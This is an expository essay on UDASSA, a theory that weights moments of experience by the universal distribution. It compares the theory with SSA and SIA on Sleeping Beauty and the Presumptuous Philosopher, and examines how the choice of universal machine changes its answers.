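# UDASSA's anthropic measure and its dependence on the universal machine

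## How UDASSA assigns probability to a moment of experience

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what to believe about who, where and when you are, and of what your existence is evidence for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates two people in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded person. You wake up in the dark, knowing all this. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Knowing that the coin is fair is not enough to determine the answer, because there are more people you could be if it landed heads.

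The two best-known rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers who count as relevantly like you. The probability of heads stays at one half, since someone in your position would exist either way. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation it contains. Heads contains two such people and tails one, so the probability of heads rises to two thirds.

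Bostrom rejects SIA and prefers a version of SSA that applies to observer-moments, which are brief moments of one observer's experience. He illustrates this with an amnesiac, the only person who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and who cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Two thirds of the amnesiac's observer-moments are in Room 1, so at any moment he should be two-thirds confident that he is there.

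UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", gives observer-moments unequal weights. The probability of being a given observer-moment is proportional to the probability that an abstract computer, running on random input, prints a description of it. Part of the attraction is that this can work for infinite populations. It is impossible to choose uniformly at random from infinitely many observer-moments, but unequal weights can shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

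### The measure

UDASSA starts by representing a moment of experience as data. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests imagining a scan of your brain at the present moment, written in some standard format as a long but finite string of bits, x.

The next step uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translating prefix. There are infinitely many such machines, and one is chosen as the reference machine, U. The relevant quantity is the probability that U prints exactly x and stops when its input bits come from fair coin tosses.

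To make the answer precise, suppose that U's programs are self-delimiting: U can tell from the bits it has already read that a program is over, so no program is the opening stretch of a longer one. A program p with |p| bits then has probability 2^(−|p|) of turning up at the start of the stream, because each toss has to match one bit. Two different programs can never both turn up there, so their probabilities simply add:

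m_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that makes U print x.

This function is the universal distribution, and its value for an observer-moment is that moment's measure. The measures of all strings add up to less than one, since some inputs set U computing forever, and most of what U prints describes nothing conscious. To get a probability, one divides by the total measure of all observer-moments:

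P(you are x) = m_U(x) / Σ m_U(y), with y running over all observer-moments.

Short programs dominate the sum. The shortest program for x has length K_U(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and contributes 2^(−K_U(x)). By the coding theorem, the longer programs together raise the total by at most a constant factor that depends on U but not on x, so m_U(x) is usually described as roughly 2^(−K_U(x)). For example, if three programs print x, one of 100 bits and two of 103, the total is 1.25 × 2^(−100), and the shortest program supplies four fifths of it.

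If the shortest program for one observer-moment is 10 bits longer than the shortest for another, the first has about 1/1,024 of the second's measure. A popular account, Putanumonit (2023), uses a gap of 20 bits, which makes one experience about a million times less likely than the other.

Longer programs can still matter if there are enough of them. For example, 1,024 programs of 110 bits have the same total weight as one program of 100 bits. Copies of a brain add measure through the same sum. If a simulated world contains two identical brains, one program can end by pointing to the first and another by pointing to the second. Both print the same x, so each adds to its measure.

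Nobody can compute m_U(x) exactly, because no general method exists for determining which programs will eventually stop. One can only approximate it from below by running more programs for longer. This is infeasible for anything as complicated as a person, so every claim about which actual observer-moments have more measure depends on an educated guess about their shortest programs.

### World and locator

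In *UD + ASSA* (2005), the programmer Hal Finney, who named the theory, guessed that programs with two parts contribute the most to our measure. Most supporters have adopted this guess. The first part computes a universe like the one we see, starting from its physical laws and initial conditions. The second part, the locator, finds one observer-moment inside that universe and prints it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a critic of the theory, calls the locator the "claw". If the first part takes n bits and the locator m bits, the program contributes 2^(−(n+m)).

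A program that simulates the universe and locates x within it might be shorter than one that writes out x directly. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, and a brain fills about a thousandth of a cubic metre, so singling out one brain-sized region takes about 278 bits. Singling out a tenth of a second in 13.8 billion years takes about 62 more, which brings the address to about 340 bits. The program must also include the laws of physics and code for converting a lump of matter into the standard format, and nobody knows how long that code would be. But a human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, and a literal record with even one bit for each would be enormously longer than any plausible set of physical laws plus an address.

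The locator's bits must be included too. A program that counts forever, printing 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, is one of the shortest there is, and it eventually prints every finite string, including the one that encodes your present experience. If only the program's length mattered, you would seem most likely to be a product of this program. Finney (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, reports that Wei Dai, who originated the theory, solved this puzzle by including the information needed both to create the mind and to find it. The counting program's output contains so much else that directions to your observer-moment would be about as long as the observer-moment itself.

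In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) does the same accounting for physical theories. He considers a "universe" made by joining all the binary numbers in order. It contains a perfect description of our universe, but the only way to specify where is to write that description out in full. Simplifying the description of the world is no gain if the bits saved are then needed to locate the observer. Hutter concludes that a theory of everything is complete only when it includes a way of locating the observer.

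Finney recognized that this is odd, since whether a pattern is conscious would seem to be an "inner" fact about the pattern. Yet on this account a mind contributes less merely because there is a lot of noise around it. He accepted the result because, he reasoned, anyone who already lets a program's length affect a mind's weight has little reason to object to letting the rest of the output affect it too.

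In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) says he is guessing that the shortest programs have this form. There are alternatives besides writing out every bit of x. A reader of Paul Christiano's version of the theory pointed out that one could compress a brain state directly, or describe it as part of a much smaller and simpler world than the real one. If the mental state of Socrates does not imply all of general relativity and quantum mechanics, a simpler imitation of ancient Athens might describe it just as well. Christiano thought the real universe still gives the shortest description, at least for someone who has seen enough of it, but neither he nor the reader gave a calculation.

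Carlsmith separates two assumptions. One is that the machine's computation builds a world and then extracts an observer's experience from it. The other is that the input is divided the same way, with one stretch of bits for the world and another for the locator. He finds the first more plausible, and the second does not follow from it, because the shortest program might use the same bits for both purposes. Suppose a string s encodes the world. A short extra instruction could make the machine reuse s as a coordinate. An observer at location s would then have a much shorter locator than the neighbours, so the length of a locator would depend on how the world part happened to be written.

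Almost all informal reasoning with UDASSA holds the world part of the program fixed and compares addresses. For example, if two people live in the same universe and one has an address 10 bits shorter, that person has 1,024 times the other's measure. If the shortest programs don't separate computing the world from locating the observer, the measure still exists, but comparing addresses is no longer a way to find it.

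Finney raised another difficulty, which he credited to Dai. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event, and every possible outcome happens on some branch. The laws remain short, but the locator now has to specify a branch as well as a place and a time. With that many splits, the locator becomes so long that a many-worlds universe would seem to contribute essentially nothing to anyone's measure. Finney considered giving up many worlds and supposing that quantum randomness comes from a short pseudo-random generator, a solution he found "really weird". The extra length would be similar for any two observer-moments of about the same date, so it need not change their relative probability. But it casts doubt on the claim that the shortest program for either one starts with our physics. Christiano hoped that the number of ways to specify an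 observer-moment would match the standard quantum probabilities, which would remove the problem, but he had not shown that it does.

### From Dai to Christiano

UDASSA developed on the "everything" mailing list, which Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to join to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai suggested as one topic what prior to hold over which universe one is in. That June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, proposed four candidate ways of spreading probability over "observer-instants". The first makes the probability of an observer-instant proportional to its weight under the universal prior, which is the UDASSA measure. The second derives the same probabilities for present experience from the machine's random inputs. The other two apply the universal prior to worlds instead. In the third, every observer-instant gets the full weight of its world,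 so a world's total grows with its population, much as under SIA. In the fourth, the observer-instants of a world share its weight equally, much as under SSA.

Dai immediately dismissed the third option because simple counting worlds, which are full of observers, would outweigh everything else. He also noted that the third and fourth options both fail for worlds with infinitely many observer-instants. He did not yet choose among the remaining options. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* on Rice's site tentatively dates the actual proposal to a message of 21 January 1999.

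The name came later, when Finney summed up his picture of the multiverse as "UD" plus "ASSA" in a post of 10 July 2005. Within days Dai was using the label too, and he recommended Finney's explanation in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Dai later abandoned the theory and argued against it in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007).

Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, seems to have developed the same theory independently. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano, 2011), posted on 2 April, proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the corresponding computation. The post did not mention UDASSA. Dai commented that this had once been his own main approach, and Christiano added a note calling the two ideas exactly the same. Christiano's second post, on 11 April, used the name and credited Dai. Rice tentatively infers independent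 invention from this sequence, which is the natural reading.

### What the self-selection assumption adds

Finney and Christiano agree about the formula but differ over the "ASSA" in the name. In his undated *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney presents the absolute self-selection assumption as an extension of Bostrom's SSA from observers to observer-moments. Under this assumption, you think of your present moment as a random selection from all the observer-moments in the universe. Bostrom had already made that extension but left the reference class open, whereas Finney's includes every observer-moment. Finney did not regard the details as fundamental. He relied mainly on the universal distribution as an account of what exists, which is information patterns, each with its measure. To connect this account with experience, he added a principle, which he admitted was vague, that you are more likely to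 be an information object of high measure.

He noticed that the principle seems to imply that you might be the number 3, because it has a very short program. His answer was to consider only objects similar to us in nature and complexity, which looks a good deal like choosing a reference class after all.

In Christiano's version of the assumption, the simplicity prior applies directly to experiences. The usual approach applies it to universes and then needs a second principle to decide which observer in a universe you are. Christiano's second post takes the probability distribution over possible experiences as the primitive object and drops the further step of concluding that the external universe is real. When a reader took him to be weighing worlds with an observer marked in them, he denied this and replied, "I just use the complexity prior for 'subjective state.'" Worlds and locators come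 in only because he expects the shortest descriptions of experiences to contain them. Given the same machine and encoding, his version and Finney's assign the same measure to every observer-moment but differ on what that measure describes.

You generally know who you are, which raises the question of what such a probability is for. In a message of 27 January 1999, Finney quoted Dai's answer, an analogy with cards. Once you have seen your hand, the odds of being dealt it no longer help you play, but they do help explain why you hold it. Finney was uneasy with the idea that his present moment is a random draw from all moments. He wondered whether his consciousness sits in Hal Finney for an instant and then jumps to a slave in ancient Rome. Dai replied on 28 January that it neither jumps around nor flows forward, and that the sense of flow is an illusion. One way to understand the word "absolute"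 is that the theory assigns a probability to being each observer-moment, but not to which moment you will experience next.

Finney does not specify U. He defines the measure relative to "an arbitrary Universal Turing Machine", relying on a theorem that the distributions of any two such machines differ by at most a constant factor. Five days after naming the theory, he was less sure that this was enough. One machine may give more measure to the first of two experiences while another gives more to the second, and he wrote that "they can't both be right".

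## What UDASSA says where SSA and SIA disagree

Finney's worry matters most in cases where SSA and SIA disagree, because those are the disputes UDASSA's supporters hope to settle. There are two standard cases.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday, so the two awakenings feel the same to her. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) separates the question of how confident Beauty should be of heads when she wakes from the question of how confident she should be if someone then tells her it is Monday.

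Under SIA, Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1/3, because tails contains two awakenings and heads only one. It rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Under SSA, her credence on waking is 1/2, provided that her awakenings are the whole reference class. It then rises to 2/3, because her awakening was certain to be on Monday under heads but had only an even chance of being on Monday under tails. People who answer 1/3 on waking are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Double halfers answer 1/2 both times.

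In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher case, two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but T1 implies 10^24 observers and T2 implies 10^36. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 is already a trillion times more likely. Under SSA, the theories remain equally likely.

Carlsmith adds that this holds only if, for all you know, you could be any of the extra observers. If you know that you live at the centre of the universe and the extra observers live elsewhere, SIA favours neither theory, while SSA favours T1 by a trillion to one.

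### Sleeping Beauty in bits

Nobody has found the shortest programs for Beauty's awakenings, so any calculation has to assume something about them. Suppose that the heads world and the tails world each take n bits, that the locator for a Monday awakening takes m bits in either world, and that the Tuesday locator takes k bits more. The two Monday awakenings then weigh 2^(−(n+m)) each, and the Tuesday awakening weighs 2^(−k) times as much. Dividing the weight of heads by the total gives

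P(heads) = 1 / (2 + 2^(−k)).

At k = 0 the probability is 1/3, the thirder's answer. At k = 1 it is 0.4, and by k = 10 it is just under 1/2. If Tuesday were the easier day to find, k would be negative and the probability would drop below 1/3; at k = −1 it is 1/4. The value of k depends on the reference machine.

The agreement with halfers at large k is partly a coincidence. Beauty's credence in heads is close to 1/2 because she is almost certain that it is Monday, so she learns very little from hearing that it is. Her answer to the second question is 1/2 for every k, which makes her nearly a double halfer.

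This toy calculation includes only one program for each awakening and assumes that each program divides into a world and a locator.

### From two awakenings to N copies

In the Presumptuous Philosopher, the same calculation applies to N copies, meaning N places in a world where the same observer-moment occurs. If the locator gives an address in space and time, and every address is L bits long, each copy adds 2^(−(n+L)). The world's total is then N · 2^(−(n+L)), which grows in proportion to N, as under SIA. Christiano reasoned this way when he wrote that two copies of you together count for twice as much as one uncopied person.

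A locator could instead search the world for everything that fits a description and then pick one item from the list of matches. Picking one of N takes about log2 N bits, so each copy has 1/N of the weight that a single match would have. As under SSA, the total weight of the copies therefore does not grow with N. With a trillion times more copies, each one needs about 40 more bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a trillion.

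A program might also number the copies from the first onward and use shorter numerals for the early ones. The numerals must be self-delimiting, which can be done by writing each number in binary and adding a zero in front for every digit after the first. Number 1 then takes 1 bit, numbers 2 and 3 take 3 bits each, and numbers 4 to 7 take 5 bits each. The first copy has weight 1/2, the next two share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and so on. The total never exceeds 1, which is twice the weight of the first copy.

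| How the locator finds a copy | Total weight of N copies | P(heads) for Beauty | Odds of T2 against T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of fixed length | Proportional to N | 1/3 | 10^12 to 1 |
| Choice from a list of matches | The same for every N | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| Number counted from the first copy | At most twice the first copy's | 4/9 | Almost exactly 1 to 1 |

The first row tacitly assumes that T2 fits its extra observers into a universe of the same size. The philosopher gets SIA's answer only in that case. If T2 has more observers because its universe is a trillion times bigger, its addresses have to be about 40 bits longer, and the philosopher's advantage disappears.

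UDASSA also cannot keep behaving like SIA as N grows without limit, because the locators for any one world are self-delimiting and so their weights cannot add up to more than 1. The resemblance can still hold for very large N. The 340-bit address estimated earlier leaves plenty of room for 10^36 observers, since distinguishing them takes only about 120 bits.

The Doomsday Argument, which predicts early human extinction from the fact that we are here now, also depends on the choice of locator. Carlsmith's version compares a humanity that ends after 200 billion people with one that reaches 200 trillion, and gives the shorter history a prior probability of 10%. If the locator picks you from a list of all humans, it needs about 10 more bits in the longer history, and the probability of the shorter one rises to about 99%. If the locator counts from the first human, the people born after you don't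 change your number, and the probability stays at 10%.

### Two readings of Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction makes predictions using the universal distribution as its prior over sequences of observations. Charlie Steiner, in *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, reads it as close to SSA. In his example, Omega, an all-powerful experimenter, tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. If there are two of you, it takes an extra bit to specify which one you are, so you should assign probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each copy. This is the list calculation with N = 2.

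Steiner had earlier estimated that a world with a trillion copies of you would be about 28 times as likely as a world with one. The estimate uses about log2 i bits to specify the i-th copy. A reader pointed out that this omits the bits that mark where each numeral ends. With those bits included, extra copies can add only a bounded amount, as in the third row of the table.

Another of Steiner's readers had concluded that Solomonoff induction makes Beauty a thirder. In terms of the version above, the argument is that "heads" already implies Monday and "Tuesday" already implies tails, so the heads awakening and the Tuesday awakening each take one bit. The Monday awakening under tails takes two bits, but it can be written in two ways, with the coin first or the day first. Two two-bit programs together weigh as much as one one-bit program, so each awakening gets a probability of 1/3. The reader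 expected the same result for any number of observers, which would give SIA in full, but could not prove it.

The argument leaves out some descriptions. If the machine accepts both orders, the heads awakening can also be described as "Monday, heads" and the Tuesday awakening as "tails, Tuesday". With these included, the weights are 3/4 for the heads awakening, 1/2 for Monday under tails and 3/4 for Tuesday, so P(heads) is 3/8, which is neither the thirder's 1/3 nor the halfer's 1/2.

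Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the locator. Steiner assumes that the program picks you out by your history. He accepts that copies might not add complexity if the program uses coordinates instead, but he thinks that case is too unlike the Presumptuous Philosopher to be relevant.

One reader suggested that the probability that Omega made a copy could depend on the surroundings, even if the coin and the copying are the same. If the only human lives in a universe full of paperclips, a short search for anything that isn't a paperclip finds this person. If Omega makes a copy, the search finds two people and needs another bit to choose between them, so the probability stays at 1/2. In a universe crowded with interesting things, coordinates might be shorter than any search. Copying then gives a program two places to point to, and the probability rises to 2/3.

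### Bets between copies

Steiner wants to defend the Presumptuous Philosopher, and his main argument is a series of bets. After the coin toss, Omega offers a deal that gives the uncopied you 2 chocolate bars and takes 1.9 from each copy. At probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, this is slightly favourable, so you accept. Omega is going to shoot one particular copy, and the next deal gives that copy 1 bar and takes 0.5 from the other. You don't know which copy you would be, so you accept again. Omega then shoots the copy. Only one of you is now left in either world, so the extra bit is no longer needed and the odds return to even. The last deal takes 2 bars from the uncopied you and gives the surviving copy 2.1, which you also accept. Over the three deals, the uncopied you breaks even, the surviving copy loses 0.3 bars and the copy that was shot loses 0.9.

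A reader replied that the odds should not return to even. Solomonoff induction weighs whole histories, and a copy had only a 50% chance of surviving, so your survival is evidence that you were never copied. The odds that you were never copied become 2 to 1, and you refuse the last deal.

This reply is harder to use for UDASSA, which gives each observer-moment its own measure instead of updating an earlier one. If the shortest locator for the later moment is a search that now has a single match, the odds are even, whatever they were before. Beauty has the same problem. With a list locator, she begins at 1/2 and stays there when she is told that it is Monday, because her new observer-moment has only one match in either world. Ordinary updating would take her to 2/3. A supporter could say that UDASSA does not link moments into a person who wins or loses over time, but then it needs some other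 account of how to make a series of bets.

Fixed-length addresses can also lead to bad bets. In Dai's 2007 message against the theory, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer. You have to bet on whether a ten-sided die landed on zero, and there are 91 copies of you if it did and one if it didn't. With fixed-length addresses, the odds are 91 to 9 in favour of zero. But if the prize is a single payment to your family outside the computer, betting on zero loses nine times out of ten. A list locator avoids this because the 91 copies together get no more weight than one copy would.

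### Infinite copies and thick computers

Unequal weights are most useful when there are infinitely many copies. Carlsmith considers a coin toss that produces a million identical people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, and infinitely many if it lands tails. Under SIA, you are certain of tails but can't divide your confidence evenly among the rooms. With the self-delimiting numerals described above, all the rooms after the millionth together contribute about a millionth of the total weight, so tails is barely more likely than heads. Christiano makes a similar point about time. The locator for an observer-moment an enormous number of steps after the beginning must include that number, so the total weight is finite even in an endless universe.

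Supporters hope that this weighting also deals with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a moment of experience and fall apart. In some cosmologies they vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same experiences. Carlsmith compares the solution to finding *Hamlet* in a world that has one copy on a pedestal and another somewhere in a library of every possible book of a certain length. "The book on the pedestal" is much shorter than directions to the right shelf in the library. He also notes that other anthropic theories can use unequal weights in infinite worlds, so this benefit is not unique to UDASSA.

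UDASSA also does not need a whole number of observers. Christiano imagines a computer two atoms thick that is running a simulation of you. Someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, which continue the same simulation independently. If two simulations count for more than one, the split has moral significance, but it is hard to say when the change happens, because the layers might have been able to run separately all along, or the two thin computers might keep checking that they agree. Christiano argues that under UDASSA the total measure stays the same, because the thick computer has two equally long locators, one for each layer, and there are still two after the split.

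A simulation on the thick computer therefore has twice the measure of the same simulation on a thin one. Dai objected by imagining that the person running your simulation offers either to move you to a thin computer or to toss a coin and shut you down if it lands heads. Each option halves your expected measure, and Dai asked whether Christiano would really be indifferent between them.

Dai describes the intuition behind this in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. An organisation is running 100 identical simulations of humanity and has almost run out of money. It can shut down 99 of them, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way. Dai would rather keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little value. He has no theory that explains this intuition, and says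 some of his own ideas conflict with it.

Christiano's result also depends on the locator. One of his readers considered a computer two atoms thick that will lose a layer if a coin lands heads. If locators are plain coordinates, the mind inside should expect tails at odds of 2 to 1. But if a locator finds the computer at an earlier time and then follows it forward, it hardly has to change when a layer is lost, so the odds stay about even. Carlsmith likewise asks why the shortest locator should choose among atoms rather than among computers. If it chose among computers, thickness would not matter.

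### Unequal weights for identical people

The weights that make infinite worlds manageable can be very unequal in finite ones. Carlsmith uses a machine that reads three equally likely symbols: 0, 1 and a marker for the end of the program. Each extra digit therefore divides a program's weight by 3. Suppose God creates a million identical people, all named Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1, and the shortest locator for each Joe is a fixed instruction followed by his room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so the Joe in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 digits, so room 1 outweighs it by more than a billion to one. Each Joe should therefore be about one-third confident that he is in room 1, whereas under SSA or SIA his confidence would be one in a million.

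Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism" and finds it hard to believe, since the Joes are equally real and physically identical. He also describes a bet in which God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, each time with no memory of the other awakening. The weights make you 75% confident that you are in room 1, so a deal that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 seems worth $5. You accept it both times and lose $40 overall. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1, each number would have one binary digit, so the rooms would get equal weight and you would refuse the deal.

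Some supporters treat the measure as a degree of concern instead of a probability. Carlsmith thinks this is no better, because it could mean giving the Joe in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the Joe in room 100.

A defender can reply that the door-number example is oversimplified, and Carlsmith agrees. Nobody knows the true shortest locator, and there is no reason to expect it to favour any particular Joe, so you should spread your confidence roughly evenly and would never accept the strange bets.

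Carlsmith answers that an even spread is a natural default among people in the same world, but that no similar default exists for comparing worlds. In another of his examples, God creates ten identical people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The rooms have prime numbers on their doors, hats of different sizes, and pigeons singing Britney Spears songs. SIA puts the probability of heads at 1/10, and SSA at 1/2. Under UDASSA, the probability depends on whether the shortest locator uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

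He also sees a trade-off in how quickly the weights decline. If they decline slowly enough to be almost equal in ordinary cases, extra copies add almost their full weight, and the Presumptuous Philosopher's argument returns. If they decline steeply, the argument fails, but identical people get very unequal weights. A list locator would avoid this trade-off in finite worlds, since the copies share a fixed total equally. But it brings back SSA's difficulties, including the Doomsday Argument, and it cannot divide a total equally among infinitely many copies.

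Carlsmith accepts approximations such as a quick estimate of what a negative Covid test shows, which is a simplified version of a full Bayesian calculation. He thinks guessing how the universal distribution treats a coin toss is different, because we have no simplified version of the search for the shortest locator. For example, someone who found fixed-length addresses and list locators equally plausible might average the answers they give and assign T2 a probability of about three quarters. That number would come entirely from the even split, which is itself a guess.

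## How far a change of machine can change the answer

Finney left the reference machine unspecified because the invariance theorem limits how far the weights given by two universal machines can differ. The theorem can be proved in a few lines, but it is harder to determine whether the limit is small compared with the disagreements that UDASSA's supporters want to settle.

### The invariance theorem

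Let U and V be two universal machines. There are positive constants c and C, which depend on the machines but not on the string, such that for every string x

c · m_U(x) ≤ m_V(x) ≤ C · m_U(x).

Since U is universal, there is a prefix t such that U, given t followed by any program p, prints whatever V prints given p. Putting t in front of each of V's programs for x gives distinct programs for U that also print x. Each is |t| bits longer than the original, so their total weight is 2^(−|t|) · m_V(x). U may have other programs for x, so m_U(x) is at least this large. Therefore m_V(x) ≤ 2^|t| · m_U(x), which gives C = 2^|t|. V is also universal, so some prefix t′ makes it imitate U, and the same argument with U and V swapped gives c = 2^(−|t′|).

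The lengths |t| and |t′| are the translation constants, and together they limit how far the odds between two strings can shift. If each prefix is 10 bits long, V might multiply one string's weight by up to 2^10 and divide another's by up to 2^10, so the odds could shift by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million.

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe. He concludes from this theorem that the choice of machine is "not important". He describes the constant factor as the probability of guessing a compiler t from one machine to the other, which in the binary case is the chance that |t| coin tosses produce t.

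In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney calls the universal distribution "dominant", meaning that it is within a constant factor of any other distribution, and suggests that this might make it the only natural choice. This definition is too strong, because the constant factor holds in both directions only between universal machines. For an ordinary computable distribution P, a program of some k bits can use further coin tosses to sample from P, so m_U(x) is at least 2^(−k) · P(x). But m_U(x) can also be far larger than P(x). If P chooses a length and then tosses a fair coin for each bit, a string of a million zeros has a probability below 2^(−1,000,000) under P, although a short program prints it.

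UDASSA itself has a similar guarantee, which also holds in one direction only. If a program can carry out another sampling rule, UDASSA gives each observer-moment at least that rule's weight divided by a factor that depends only on how complicated the rule is. Some supporters claim that such a factor limits the difference in both directions and for any rule, which is too strong. SSA and SIA both become rules that a program can carry out once someone supplies a suitable computable prior over worlds and a procedure for finding the observers in them. The guarantee then covers both, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

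### A machine built around one string

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the constants allow a string's probability to change between machines. He takes a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on a natural machine U. He then defines a second machine, V, which prints s and stops if the first input bit is 0, and runs U on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. V is universal because it can run any program for U after a leading 1, but it prints s on half of all random inputs. The probability of s is therefore about 2^(−1,000,000) on U and more than 1/2 on V.

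The same construction works for a string s with a complexity of 1,000 bits on U. The measure of s on V is 1/2 + m_U(s)/2, while every other string has half the measure it had on U. The odds of s against any other string therefore rise by a factor of about 2^1000. This is consistent with the theorem, because U needs a prefix containing the information in s to imitate V, and that prefix is roughly 1,000 bits long.

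If s is an observer-moment, then on V you should be more than 50% confident that you are in that moment. Carlsmith points out that someone could support any prediction by choosing the machine in this way. For example, you could justify expecting your desk to turn into an elephant by choosing a machine whose shortest programs print the experience of watching it happen.

Müller agrees that V seems unnatural, but notes that algorithmic information theory has no obvious way to prefer U. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, also accepts that a specially constructed language can give an arbitrarily complex string an arbitrarily short description. It proposes using a single unbiased language for everything, but that requires a way to tell which languages are biased. Dai made the same complaint when he gave up the theory. In *against UD+ASSA,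 part 2* (2007), he observed that there are infinitely many universal machines, and so infinitely many universal distributions, and asked of any favoured machine, "Why that UTM and not some other?"

### One experience in several worlds

In Müller's example, changing the machine changes the odds between two strings. Beauty's possible awakenings, however, feel exactly alike, so they are all the same string x. Her credence in heads is the share of m_U(x) that comes from programs that simulate the heads world. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter m_U(x), but it doesn't limit how much the change can alter that share. Two machines could give x the same measure, with a third of it coming from the heads world on one machine and half on the other.

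The proof would extend to these shares if translation preserved the world a program simulates, so that U imitating V's simulation of heads also counted as simulating heads. That is plausible, but it needs a rule for deciding which world a program simulates. The definition of the universal distribution doesn't provide one, because it uses only the lengths of programs and what they print.

A simpler way to recover the bound is to wait until the observations differ. Suppose the experimenters show Beauty the coin before she goes back to sleep. Seeing heads and seeing tails are different strings, so the theorem limits the odds between them, but only very loosely. If U gives the thirder's odds of 1 to 2 and both translation constants are 10 bits, the theorem allows V's probability of heads to be anywhere from one in two million to 99.9998%.

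### The constant compared with the dispute

SSA and SIA differ by a factor of 2 in Sleeping Beauty and by about 2^40 in the Presumptuous Philosopher. Neither Finney nor Müller compares these factors with a translation constant, but the comparison is simple arithmetic and doesn't require a machine as contrived as one with a single string built in.

Let W be a machine that reads one bit and then runs U on the rest of its input. If the first bit is 1, W prints whatever U outputs. If it is 0, W prints U's output only if it passes some test, such as containing an image of a coin lying heads up. A string that passes the test keeps the measure it had under U, and every other string loses half. If U gives odds of 1 to 2 for seeing heads against seeing tails, W gives even odds, so Beauty's credence in heads rises from 1/3 (the thirder answer) to 1/2 (the halfer answer).

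A similar machine can answer the philosopher's argument. Its test is whether the string records an experimental result in favour of T1, the theory with fewer observers, and it uses a particular 41-bit prefix in place of the single 1. Strings that fail the test now need about 40 more bits than strings that pass, which is enough to turn SIA's trillion-to-one odds in favour of T2 into roughly even odds. W can still imitate U with a 41-bit prefix.

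The different kinds of locator produce the same effect without any test. Suppose that a machine can find the philosopher either by a fixed-length address or by searching for a list of matches. Let the addresses contribute a total weight of A in the world of T2. They contribute A/2^40 in the world of T1, which has a trillion times fewer observers. The list search contributes the same weight, B, in both. The odds of T2 against T1 are then

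(A + B) / (A/2^40 + B).

| Weight of the list search, B | Odds of T2 against T1 |
|---|---|
| 2^10 times A | Almost exactly 1 to 1 |
| Equal to A | 2 to 1 |
| A divided by 2^20 | About a million to 1 |
| A divided by 2^50 | About a trillion to 1 |

Between the first row and the last, the relative description length of a search changes by 60 bits, less than it takes to store an eight-letter word as ordinary text. Adding a built-in search instruction to a machine could easily make that much difference.

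Some machines give answers that neither side defends, such as the 1/4 that the toy formula for Beauty gave when Tuesday's locator was one bit shorter than Monday's (k = −1). The formula also assumes that the heads and tails worlds have programs of the same length. If the tails world needs h more bits, then

P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−h) · (1 + 2^(−k))).

With k = 0 and h = 1, the answer is 1/2, the same as the halfer's but for unrelated reasons. With k = 0 and h = 2, it is 2/3. The choice of machine can therefore change which side of the coin is more likely, which is what worried Finney.

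These examples use only a few dozen bits. Translation constants between practical programming languages may be much larger, since even a 1,000-byte interpreter takes 8,000 bits. If two machines each needed an interpreter of that size to imitate the other, the theorem would guarantee only that their odds differ by at most a factor of 2^16,000. But if V needed 8,000 extra bits for every string, all the odds would be the same as on U. Odds change only when the extra length varies between strings, and the theorem doesn't determine how much it varies.

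UDASSA's odds depend on the difference between two complexities. In these cases the difference is between one and about 40 bits, however long the brain scan is. A change of machine can therefore still matter, even though a scan is extremely long and Müller says that a fixed constant matters little when the strings are long enough.

Carlsmith objects more generally to defending a choice of machine on the grounds that it is only finitely worse than any other. He compares this defense to a student protesting that she would have finished her homework in some finite amount of time, when what matters is whether she finished it in the time she had. He adds that an arbitrary finite number is likely to be larger than any particular amount of evidence we have, since most finite numbers are.

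### Whether more evidence would help

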